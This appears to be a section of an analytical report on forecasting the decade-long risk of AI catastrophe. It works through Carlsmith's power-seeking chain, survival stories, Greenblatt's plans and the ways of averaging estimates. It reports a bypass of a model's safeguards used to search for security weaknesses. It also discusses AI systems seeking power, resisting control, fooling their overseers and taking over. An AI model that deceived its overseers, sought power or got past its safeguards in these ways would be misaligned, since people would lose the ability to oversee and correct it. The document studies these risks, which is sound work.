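Cyberattacks are a more immediate concern. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government restricted access to it, reportedly because Amazon had found a way to bypass the model's safeguards and use it to search for security weaknesses. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, after Anthropic had improved its defences. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* also reports that Anthropic argued the workaround gave attackers no more help than other public models did.

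That argument concerns marginal risk, the danger that one model adds to what already exists. Marginal risk matters when a company decides whether to release a model, but p0 has to include the total danger. If five companies each offer a model that adds no danger beyond that of the other four, each can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even if criminals can use any of the five to attack a power grid.

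Anthropic's August report does not treat cyberattacks as a separate main threat, which Mowshowitz finds odd. He thinks the company's reason is that they are not catastrophic enough by themselves. This is defensible for a single attack, but in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, repeated attacks could contribute to a collapse that none of them would cause alone.

One company's report also can't cover the rest of the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But it was a month-long pilot, and p0 must also cover developers that publish no assessment and anyone who steals or copies a model.

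### From "low" to a number

The counts above are real data, but the judgments about catastrophe are expressed only in words. Public warnings can be just as hard to use. Paul Christiano sees a "reasonable chance" that, within six months, a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls the prediction of an overthrow that soon an outlier even among people who worry about AI. Christiano's statement gives no number and does not specify whether RSI would come first, so it cannot be used as an estimate of p0.

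A forecaster therefore has to supply her own numbers, and the trend matters as much as the starting point. The following table gives the risk of an existential catastrophe over ten years without a crossing, for two invented levels of risk in the first year:

| Change in yearly risk | Starting at 0.01% | Starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a fifth each year | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Stays the same | 0.1% | 1% |
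| Rises by half each year | 1.1% | 11% |

Many people would call both starting levels "low". The yearly risk could fall if companies fix the faults that incidents expose, or rise if models improve faster than safeguards do.

If ten years pass without a crossing, AI research has probably turned out harder to automate than many now expect, or governments have stopped the process. Models would then probably be weaker, or under tighter control, than in a typical forecast for 2036, which is a reason to doubt the steepest upward trend. But p0 also covers the case in which AI does nearly all the research and the acceleration still does not sustain itself.

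A p0 between about 0.1% and 5% for the decade seems reasonable, though this is a judgement and nobody can derive it from the incident counts or the risk reports. Going much lower would require confidence that safeguards will keep working on models that do not exist yet, and going much higher would require a specific account of how AI could do irreparable harm before the people who still build and study it could stop it.

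## Estimating the risk after the boundary

AI development has not crossed the boundary, so there are no accidents or near misses beyond it to count. Every figure for p1, the conditional risk after a crossing, therefore rests on argument or judgement. Researchers have multiplied the probabilities of the steps that lead to disaster, multiplied the chances that each protection fails, estimated the risk for different levels of effort, or stated how likely they think various outcomes are. None of these estimates is conditional on self-sustaining RSI, so a forecaster has to adapt them before using them.

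### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided one route to catastrophe into six premises. He considers AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for those plans. The worry is that they would seek power because power helps with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, with 2070 as the deadline:

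| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
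| This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought developers might avoid building dangerous systems because they can train AI against visible power-seeking and will find many faults in tests. He also doubted that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would lead to the loss of everything, because companies and governments would have strong reasons to respond.

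In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Even if he had become certain that people could build such systems and would have strong incentives to, the product would have risen only to 9.9% with his other probabilities unchanged. So earlier dates for powerful AI cannot fully explain the increase on their own.

The 9.9% is also a starting point for p1, since it leaves out the question of whether anyone builds powerful AI. But Carlsmith wrote that he was less focused than some on recursive self-improvement. He noted that if AI development becomes more and more automated, people may have less time to learn from failures and correct them. A forecaster who accepts this should raise some of his probabilities for the world after the boundary. The last two columns show what happens with invented increases:

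| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Less time to correct failures | Less time, and harder alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Power-seeking causes $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| It disempowers humanity | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **Risk** | **9.9%** | **21%** | **32%** |

Moderate changes to three premises more than triple the risk.

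Some philosophers reject instrumental convergence, the idea behind the whole chain. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that its leading defences do not establish what the argument for catastrophe needs, which is that AI would go as far as permanently disempowering people. An agent can find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. A delivery company would benefit from more vans, but it would not try to overthrow the government to get them.

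*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists two more premises that the argument requires: that the tendency is difficult to remove reliably before release, and that superhuman AI systems seeking power could do catastrophic harm. It also observes that earlier papers by Thorstad and another philosopher, Gallow, mainly find too little support for the claim that AI will seek power, rather than showing that it won't. A reader convinced by Thorstad should therefore lower her estimate, but not to zero. If she halves the 65% for harmful power-seeking, the 9.9% becomes 4.9%.

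### The multiple stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can produce a low number whatever the subject. Many people hesitate to give any step more than about 80%, but ten steps at 80% multiply to about 11%, while ten at 95% multiply to about 60%. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple stage fallacy, and Carlsmith discusses it as a possible fault in his own method.

People may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. To estimate the chance that AI disempowers humanity, a forecaster has to picture a world in which AI systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage, even though everyone had reasons to prevent it. If she pictures today's world instead and estimates 15% rather than Carlsmith's 40%, the final figure falls from 5.1% to 1.9%.

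The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For example, someone might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity even if there were no strong incentive to build it. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe, and would add a percentage point or two for the routes it misses.

To check whether the number of steps had affected his answer, he reworked the argument with three premises: people can build such systems (65%), safe ones are much harder to build (35%), and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. He also reworded the premises to describe how things could go well and got a 95% chance of avoiding this catastrophe. But by then he was used to the six premises and deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so the agreement is weak evidence. A better test would be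 to give the long version to one group of people and the short version to another.

Carlsmith also points out that a short argument has the opposite fault, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. Someone who goes straight to "30%" may never have asked whether people would respond to the early damage. The multiplication is correct as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. People commit the fallacy when they choose the probabilities, and a forecaster can guard against it by asking whether she would be surprised if each premise turned out to be false.

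When he put low and high values into the chain, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity could survive. They describe four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
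- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity survives if any one of these works. To find the risk, they multiply the probabilities that each fails, given that the ones before it have failed. They illustrate this with five imaginary people, who give each story the following chances of success. The bottom row multiplies only the failures of alignment and oversight, which gives the risk once extremely powerful AI exists:

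| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |
| **The same, once powerful AI exists** | **1%** | **25%** | **30%** | **72%** | **81%** |

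The pessimist's risk of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ by a factor of only nine on each story. (The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to their chances of survival, which differ by a factor of about three.)

Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers because each story faces a serious difficulty. Money and talent keep flowing into AI, which makes a technical plateau less likely. A ban would need worldwide agreement, even though each country and company would have a reason to cheat. AI systems may compete with people for resources and resist plans to control them, so their goals could easily conflict with ours. Oversight has to become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful.

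"AI Survival Stories" concludes that the risk is probably at least 5%. Suppose someone is 80% confident that AI will hit one of the two plateaus. To keep the overall risk below 5%, she must also be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work in the remaining cases. This is a good way to test a low estimate because it shows what else a person has to believe. Similarly, someone with a high estimate must think that alignment and oversight together have less than a one-in-five chance of working.

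Both this method and Carlsmith's multiply conditional probabilities, so the multiple stage fallacy applies to survival stories too. If the moderate optimist thought of a fifth way to survive and also gave it 50%, her estimate of the risk would fall from 6.25% to 3.1%. Cappelen and colleagues leave out other ways to survive, which makes their figure too high, though they acknowledge that one could add an "other" category. Carlsmith's figure is too low because he leaves out other routes to disaster.

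The survival stories also fail together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose alignment has a 50% chance of working and oversight, tested on its own, would work 60% of the time. Multiplying the chances of failure gives a 20% risk. But AI that has fooled people about its goals has probably fooled its overseers too. If oversight works only 30% of the time once alignment has failed, the risk is 35%.

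Their time frame of a few thousand years matters even more for p1, because even very good oversight is likely to fail over that long a period. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 1% chance of failing within ten years and about a 63% chance within a thousand. A forecaster looking ahead one decade should therefore be more optimistic about oversight than someone with the same view of the technology who is looking ahead a thousand years.

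She must also decide how much probability to give the two plateaus. Self-improvement could still run into scientific obstacles after a crossing, and governments could still stop it, so her p1 should lie between the values in the two bottom rows of the table.

### Risk at different levels of effort

The estimates so far average over everything that companies and governments might do. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, separates these possibilities. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. His plans run from A to E, and each assumes less political will than the one before and so leaves less time for safety work:

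| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years, while AI advances slowly |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | A leading AI company | The two to nine months by which it leads its rivals |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | A limited amount of computing power |
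| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These estimates differ by a factor of more than ten, even though his views about the technology are the same in both. Quoting either number without its plan therefore leaves out the most important information.

To get a single p1 from such estimates, a forecaster has to weight each plan's estimate by the plan's probability given a crossing. If she moves ten percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A, her p1 falls by 6.8 points. But she should not assume that effort causes the whole difference in risk between the plans. For instance, governments might cooperate closely only after a terrible accident, and a world that has had such an accident may have more dangerous AI.

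Greenblatt thinks people should focus mainly on improving Plans C and D. This is reasonable if Plan A is unlikely, even though Plan A is much safer. Plan C ends with a fast and perhaps untidy handover of the remaining work to AI, and Plan D also aims to prepare for a handover. Bowkis and colleagues think people would find it hard to tell whether such a handover was safe.

According to Tremlett's *AI 2040* (2026), Greenblatt and five other named authors have since detailed Plan A in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that appeared in July 2026. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project, which published it, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

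Such a delay complicates a ten-year estimate. If the plan works, most of the danger comes after the decade ends, so Greenblatt's 7% is not the risk by 2036. Part of the plan's benefit is a lower regime weight w1, because the delay makes a crossing within the decade less likely. The plan could also raise p1. If the agreement collapsed after several years, countries would have more chips and better methods for a race, and AI might improve faster than it would have without the delay.

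People who favour a slow, controlled approach and people who think it would fail disagree mostly about how much a year of safety work achieves. Greenblatt evidently thinks ten years of safety work would prevent most takeovers. Someone who thinks nobody understands the hard parts of alignment would expect much less from those ten years.

### Christiano's direct estimates

Paul Christiano took a simpler approach in 2023 and stated how likely he thought various outcomes were. The first section gave his main figures. He thought that nearly all of the takeover risk fell within ten years of someone building powerful AI, so one can treat the figures as covering the same period and subtract:

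| | Total | Most people die |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 11% |
| Humanity damages its future in another way | 24% | 9% |
| **Together** | **46%** | **20%** |

On these figures, about half of AI takeovers kill most people. Christiano thought many people might survive because AI could care about humans at least a little. More than half of the lasting damage in these figures comes from causes other than a takeover, so someone who asks only about rogue AI will miss most of it.

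Christiano split the 22% further. He put 15% on a takeover by AI that people built, and 7% on that AI not taking over but building smarter AI, with a takeover following later. This 7% includes the chance that AI builds a successor at all, so it can't be used as p1, which assumes a crossing. Some of the 15% could also happen after a crossing, if the AI that people built got out of control while designing its successor. Still, the split shows that a thoughtful expert put most of the takeover risk on AI built by people. The part of that risk that needs no crossing belongs in p0.

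Like Greenblatt, he thought effort made a large difference. He put the chance of a takeover at perhaps 80–90% if nobody ever tried to prevent one. He added that "no effort" has no clear meaning, since even a company that cares only about profit wants its products to obey.

Christiano presented all these figures as rough guesses. He said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days, and that only the 15% figure had much to do with his own research.

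His recent statements sound more alarmed but contain no percentages. In September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). This is notable because he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. The statement could mean that he now expects powerful AI sooner, that he thinks it will be more dangerous when it comes, or both, and only a change in how dangerous he thinks it is would change p1.

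### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not rely on any of these figures. They made the case in 2024 and reissued it in 2026 with a new preface, under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A probability has no authority of its own, they argue. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. They see three ways in which a forecaster could convince a sceptic:

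1. **Past cases.** An insurer can predict a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Extinction caused by AI has no useful reference class. The extinction of animals or the industrial revolution reveals nothing about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.
2. **A theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and society will develop.
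3. **Personal judgement.** This can be convincing if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions, but nobody has a record on AI catastrophes.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts can be useful to researchers and private companies. But they argue that a government needs reasons it can explain to the people its policies would harm, such as those who would lose access to open AI models.

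Carlsmith's 5% is no more reliable than the six guesses behind it, even though his chain has premises and a conclusion, like a theory. His own range of 1–40% is too wide to settle most policy questions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rejects a single multiplication for all kinds of AI catastrophe. It treats each way one could happen separately and gives no overall probability, because evidence for one step does not support the rest.

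The chain still helps people find where they disagree, and researchers can gather evidence on some of its parts. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated Carlsmith's premises as a longer list of claims. One is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can investigate that claim today, although a positive result would not tell them the probability of catastrophe.

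The survival stories are easier to defend, at least as a check for consistency. Someone who puts the risk below 5% has to explain which protection she trusts, even if nobody can measure how reliable the protections are. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they have nothing to explain because they give no number. That is fair for a commentator, but a government that leaves AI alone is also risking other people's lives, and it owes them a reason.

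Greenblatt's estimates are more useful for ranking plans than for stating the size of the risk. If the true risks were half as large as he thinks, Plan A would still be much safer than Plan E. But the ranking also depends on his judgement, and a government deciding whether to pay for a ten-year delay would need to know roughly how much the delay would reduce the risk.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt came second out of 413 entries in a 2025 contest on predicting AI progress. This is a good reason to take him seriously on how fast AI will improve within a year, but a much weaker reason to trust his estimates of 7% and 75%, which depend on how people and superhuman AI would behave in a situation nobody has seen.

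The objection is strongest against Christiano's figures, because he offered no calculation that a sceptic could examine. He did not claim to have one, but a minister who reads "46%" in a briefing may not know that Christiano could have said a third or two-thirds on another day.

Carlsmith replies to this kind of scepticism that people cannot avoid betting on the future, because their actions depend on what they expect. He is right that refusing to estimate the risk doesn't make a decision neutral, but the bet needn't rest on one person's number. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that "researchers put the risk at 10%" is not enough to justify a costly law. Their argument is less convincing against a policy that would make sense at any risk between 5% and 50%, because its supporters don't need an exact figure.

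### Which differences are real

Some of the distance between these figures disappears when they refer to the same situation. Carlsmith's 5% includes a large chance that nobody builds powerful AI by 2070, while Christiano's 22% more or less assumes that somebody has. The moderate optimist in *AI Survival Stories* is an invented example, but her numbers change in the same way:

| Estimate | As published | Assuming that powerful AI exists |
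|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5% | 10% |
| Moderate optimist | 6% | 25% |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | About 22% |

The largest published figure is more than four times the smallest, but only two and a half times as large when both are based on the same assumption. Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10% would narrow the gap further. If he still gave a 52% chance that people could build such AI and had strong incentives to, his later estimate would imply a risk of more than 19% when both conditions hold.

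Other differences come from definitions. Cappelen and colleagues count a loss of personal autonomy as destruction, but not AI rule that leaves people free in their private lives. Christiano and Greenblatt count any takeover. Predicting extinction is a stronger claim than any of these, because it requires explaining why no group would survive when people live all over the world in very different conditions.

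The estimate also has to account for the deadline. Suppose a crossing brings a 30% risk of catastrophe, spread evenly over the next five years. All of this risk counts if the crossing comes in the second year of the decade, but if it comes at the end of the eighth, only two of the five years fall before the deadline, and the risk within the decade is 12%. p1 also includes crossings that soon fizzle out, so it should be somewhat lower than most estimates of the danger from superintelligence.

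A p1 between about 5% and 50% for the decade seems reasonable. An estimate below 5% would require confidence in safety methods that nobody has tried on AI that builds its own successors. An estimate above 50% would require confidence that those methods will usually fail, which does not follow from the argument that people cannot test them in advance.

Most of the disagreement within that range would remain even if everyone used the same definitions. Thorstad and Carlsmith disagree about whether capable AI would seek power. People also disagree about whether governments and companies would act on smaller failures before a large one, and whether they would still have time to act after the boundary is crossed. Greenblatt expects ten years of well-supported safety work to remove most of the risk, while others expect it to achieve little. Even people who agree that AI will take over can disagree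 about what happens next. Christiano thought that most people would survive about half the time, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die.

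## Combining the regimes into one estimate

Imagine two forecasters, Maria and Tom, who both put the risk of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 10.2%. They start from very different (invented) figures:

| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crossing (w1) | 40% | 10% |
| Risk given a crossing (p1) | 24% | 93% |
| Risk given no crossing (p0) | 1% | 1% |
| Crossings add (w1 × p1) | 9.6 points | 9.3 points |
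| Decades without a crossing add (w0 × p0) | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |
| **Headline estimate** | **10.2%** | **10.2%** |

Maria thinks a crossing is fairly likely and usually survivable, while Tom thinks it is unlikely and almost always fatal. Their headline estimates are about the same, so anyone who compares only those will miss the disagreement.

### What Maria and Tom should believe later

If AI development crosses the boundary, Maria should raise her estimate to 24% and Tom should raise his to 93%. If they somehow learn that no crossing will happen within the decade, both should lower their estimates to 1%. In either case, they would only have learned which of their two conditional risks applies, and their views on how dangerous RSI is would not have changed. For the same reason, if RSI began and Evan Hubinger then gave a much higher figure than ">10%", that would not show his earlier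 figure was mistaken.

A forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For Maria, 40% × 24% + 60% × 1% = 10.2%. If she announced 5% today but kept all her other beliefs, she would expect her estimate to rise to 10.2% on average once she knew about the crossing, so she would already have a reason to raise it. This principle is called conservation of expected evidence. Similarly, a forecaster who is sure that next year's alignment results will lower her estimate should lower it now.

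Maria should also update her estimate as years pass without a crossing. Her 40% chance of a crossing over ten years corresponds to about 5% a year. If five years pass without one, the chance of a crossing in the remaining five is about 23%, and her estimate of the risk over those five years should fall to about 6%. But if the yearly chance is still 5% at that point, a new estimate for the next ten years should again be 10.2%.

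### Which figure is most worth learning about

The same news can change Maria's and Tom's headline estimates very differently. If new measurements raise the chance of a crossing by ten percentage points, Maria's estimate rises to 12.5% and Tom's to 19.4%. If an advance in alignment lowers the risk after a crossing by ten points, Maria's headline estimate falls to 6.2%, but Tom's falls only to 9.2%.

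It also matters how uncertain each figure is. Reasonable ranges for the decade to late 2036 are 25–75% for w1, 5–50% for p1 and 0.1–5% for p0. The next table changes one of Maria's figures at a time and leaves the other two as they are:

| Figure | Range | Maria's headline estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crossing | 25–75% | 7–18% |
| Risk given a crossing | 5–50% | 3–21% |
| Risk given no crossing | 0.1–5% | 10–13% |

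The headline estimate ranges from about 1%, with all three figures at the bottom of their ranges, to about 39%, with all three at the top. The risk given a crossing affects the estimate most, but it is also the hardest to learn about before a crossing happens. Forecasters will probably learn more about w1 in the next year or two, because companies can already measure how fast AI research is accelerating.

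Learning more about the risk is most useful when it could change a decision. A government that would regulate AI at any risk above 2% gains little from finding out whether the true figure is 7% or 18%.

### Adding time

The basic formula treats a decade as a single block. A simple model that goes year by year shows how the risk from present systems can stay low while the ten-year risk is high. Its figures are also invented:

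1. In each year before a crossing, there is a 0.1% chance that present systems cause a catastrophe.
2. If they do not, there is a 15% chance that AI development crosses the boundary that year.
3. A crossing brings a one-off 20% risk of catastrophe. The model then stops, whatever the outcome.
4. If there is no crossing, the next year begins in the same way.

The chance of catastrophe in the first year is 0.1% + 99.9% × 15% × 20%, or about 3.1%. The chance of getting through the year with neither a catastrophe nor a crossing is 99.9% × 85%, or about 84.9%. The second year therefore adds only 84.9% of 3.1%, the third adds 84.9% of that, and so on:

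ten-year risk = 3.1% × (1 + 0.849 + 0.849² + … + 0.849⁹) ≈ 17%

| Year | Chance that the year begins before the boundary | Risk from present systems that year, if so | Total risk by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 85% | 0.1% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 52% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 23% | 0.1% | 16.5% |

Crossings account for about 16 of the 16.5 percentage points, and present systems for the other half point. An engineer who assessed the current systems in any of these years would correctly report an annual risk of 0.1%. Someone who multiplied that by ten to estimate the risk for the decade would get 1% and miss nearly all of the danger.

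In the model, halving the risk at the crossing lowers the ten-year risk from 16.5% to 8.5%. Halving the yearly chance of a crossing lowers it only to 11.5%, because many of the delayed crossings still happen within the ten years.

The model assumes that the yearly chance of a crossing stays constant and that a 2027 crossing would be as dangerous as a 2035 one. If safety research reduced the risk at crossing by a tenth each year (from 20% to 18%, then to 16.2%), the ten-year risk would be about 12%. Delaying a crossing would then reduce the risk more than the model predicts. But a later crossing could be more dangerous, because companies would have more chips.

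The model also leaves out any risk that remains after people survive a crossing. *Charting the precipice* gives the usual reason, which is that aligned AI would not itself be a threat and would probably deal with the other threats to humanity. But people might survive because the process fizzled out, and still not know how to align a stronger AI. If the survivors faced a further risk of 1% a year, the ten-year total would be about 20%.

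A constant yearly risk is a reasonable simplification for a decade but not for the distant future. In the discussion under *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a commenter notes that constant risk makes extinction eventually certain. The discussion also includes an argument that the risk should fall, since a much larger population should be harder to wipe out.

### Three meanings of "bimodal"

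People often call AI risk "bimodal", meaning that something has two separate peaks. It could be any of three things:

| What has two peaks | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | Humanity either dies out or flourishes |
| One person's credence over levels of risk | Maria thinks that the risk will turn out to be either 24% or 1% |
| The opinions of many people | In a poll, most people answer either "under 1%" or "over 50%" |

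None of these implies the others. Someone who is certain that the risk is exactly 10%, and that survivors will live in paradise, expects one of two extreme outcomes but has only one level of risk in mind. If a thousand people thought exactly like Maria, each would have two peaks in their credence, but a poll would show a single peak at 10.2%.

Two peaks in a poll seem to show that people belong to two camps with different ways of thinking. They can also come from the answer scale. Suppose that people's opinions form a single bell curve when one measures them in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The curve is centred on odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% risk), and about two-thirds of people are within a factor of 100 of that, which means between roughly 0.1% and 92%. A poll with four options would then give this result:

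| Answer | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | 30% |
| 1–10% | 20% |
| 10–50% | 18% |
| Over 50% | 32% |

The poll appears to show two camps, although the underlying opinions have only one peak. "Under 1%" covers everything from one in a hundred to one in a trillion, so many of the people who choose it disagree with each other. A pollster would also have to ask people for their reasons to find out whether there really are two camps.

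### Whether the future is all or nothing

The claim about outcomes is the most ambitious of the three. *Quick polls on AGI doom* describes a survey of thousands of AI experts in which the answers covered a wide variety of good and bad outcomes, but some people expected either extinction or bliss. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, uses the name "Dichotomy" for a strong version of this view. It holds that the value of the future will almost certainly be either close to zero or very high, whatever we do. MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy and reject them all:

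- **Any decent civilisation eventually becomes nearly ideal.** They reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and simply not care.
- **There is a limit to how good the future can be, and most civilisations that survive will get close to it.** They reply that there is no matching limit to how bad it can be, so the futures in which humanity survives could still differ enormously.
- **The best use of resources is so much better than any other that nothing else counts.** They reply that different groups may control different parts of space, and only some of them may use their share well. The result could then be anywhere between worthless and ideal.

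Forethought's last objection is that someone who is uncertain, with half her credence on an all-or-nothing future (Dichotomy) and half on an even spread of outcomes, should expect a fair chance of something in between. The objection would fail if the best futures were vastly better under Dichotomy than under the alternative, but Forethought finds no good reason to think they are.

*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* reaches a similar conclusion from arguments about AI itself. It argues that the future will probably remain a compromise between many parties, as it is now, and that weaker AI will probably have changed the world, and on balance made it more resilient, before any AI can permanently disempower humanity. AI may also be superhuman at science without being superhuman at everything, and people may find it easier to trade with AI than many suppose.

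A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the Forethought paper, defends a weaker form of Dichotomy. He thinks most things that could lock in a worse future would leave it less than a tenth as good as it might have been. The weaker form is more plausible because it allows for differences among bad futures and among good ones.

The dispute affects how much a risk estimate depends on the definition of catastrophe. If almost all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible, the threshold for a "drastic" loss hardly matters. But suppose 10% of futures are worthless and another 20% are half as good as they could have been. A forecaster who counts the loss of half the future's value as a catastrophe will report a 30% risk, and one who does not will report 10%.

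Reducing the risk of catastrophe can also lower the expected value of the future. Forethought imagines a world government that cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but makes the future 5% worse. If a good future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value falls from 99 to 95.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, argues that we probably live in a world where the risk from out-of-control AI is below 3%, and gives a best estimate of 1.6%. Its author arrived at these figures as follows:

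1. He asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to give a probability for each of six steps to catastrophe, adapted from Carlsmith's chain of premises.
2. For each step, he picked one person's answer at random. He then multiplied the six answers to get the risk in one simulated world.
3. He repeated this 5,000 times.

About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, while about one in twenty had a risk of 50% or more. This surprised him because the average answers to the six questions multiply to 18.7%. When he asked people directly for the overall risk, their average answer was 23.2%.

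Most of the simulated worlds are fairly safe because one low answer in a chain reduces the result by more than a high answer can restore. Five steps at 60% multiply to 7.8%. If one of them drops to 10%, the product falls to 1.3%. Raising another step to 100%, the highest possible value, only brings it to 2.2%.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, one converts each world's risk into odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root for *n* worlds, and converts the result back into a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same risks is about 9.6%, six times as high.

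A single person who wants to know what odds to bet at should use the arithmetic mean. Suppose an insurer covers 200 ships. Half are sound and have a 1% chance of sinking this year. The other half have hidden cracks and a 39% chance. Nobody can tell which are which. The insurer should expect 1 sound ship and 39 cracked ones to sink, or 40 out of 200, so the risk for any given ship is 20%:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
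|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (1% + 39%) / 2 | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | √(1/99 × 39/61), converted back to a probability | 7.4% |

If the insurer charges $7.40 for every $100 of cover, it collects $1,480 on 200 such policies and pays out $4,000. An estimate of 7.4% also breaks the rule that today's estimate must equal the average of the possible later ones. An inspector who examined the ship tomorrow would say either 1% or 39%, which average 20%.

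The essay borrows its method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people have found no aliens. An average can mislead when the quantity is the number of alien civilisations. If there is an even chance of ten billion civilisations and of none, the average is five billion, yet nobody should be surprised to find none. The average of several possible risks is different because it is itself a probability, and it is the one a person needs to make decisions.

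The essay is still right that the spread matters. Funders might spend quite differently at a risk of 1% than at a risk of 50%, so it's worth trying to find out which is closer to the truth. The same person can consistently say that the risk is probably below 3% and that they would bet at about 10%, just as most lottery tickets are worthless although the average ticket is worth something.

Another problem is that the simulated worlds come from disagreement between people, but the essay treats them as one person's uncertainty. Drawing each step's probability from a different respondent also separates answers that belong together. Suppose an optimist gives 10% to each of three steps and a pessimist gives 90% to each. Their own totals are 0.1% and 72.9%, which average 36.5%, but mixing their answers at random gives an average of only 12.5%. Keeping each respondent's answers together raised the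 arithmetic mean of the essay's survey from about 9.6% to about 17%.

### Averaging the estimates of several people

The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend when the estimates come from different people. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean is 3.2%. If the second expert instead says one in a million, the arithmetic mean only falls to 5.0%, but the geometric mean falls to 0.03%. Supporters think this drop is right because an expert who gives such an extreme answer may well have strong evidence.

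Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* report that the geometric method does better than the arithmetic mean on yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site. One of them also simulated experts who follow the same stream of news but stop at different times. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts, so a method that gives extreme forecasts more influence does better.

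The post itself argues for the arithmetic mean. Suppose that exactly one of three events will happen, and three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric method gives each event 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.4%. Scaling the figures up to 100% would make the probability of the first event depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two. The arithmetic mean gives each event a third.

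*Average probabilities, not log odds* also points out that one unreliable person can pull a geometric mean down as far as he likes by adding zeros after the decimal point in his answer. The arithmetic mean is right if one expert has the correct model and nobody knows which expert it is. Neither mean is right if the experts hold independent evidence. If two people start at 50% and each drops to 25% after a separate discovery, someone who knows about both discoveries should say 10%.

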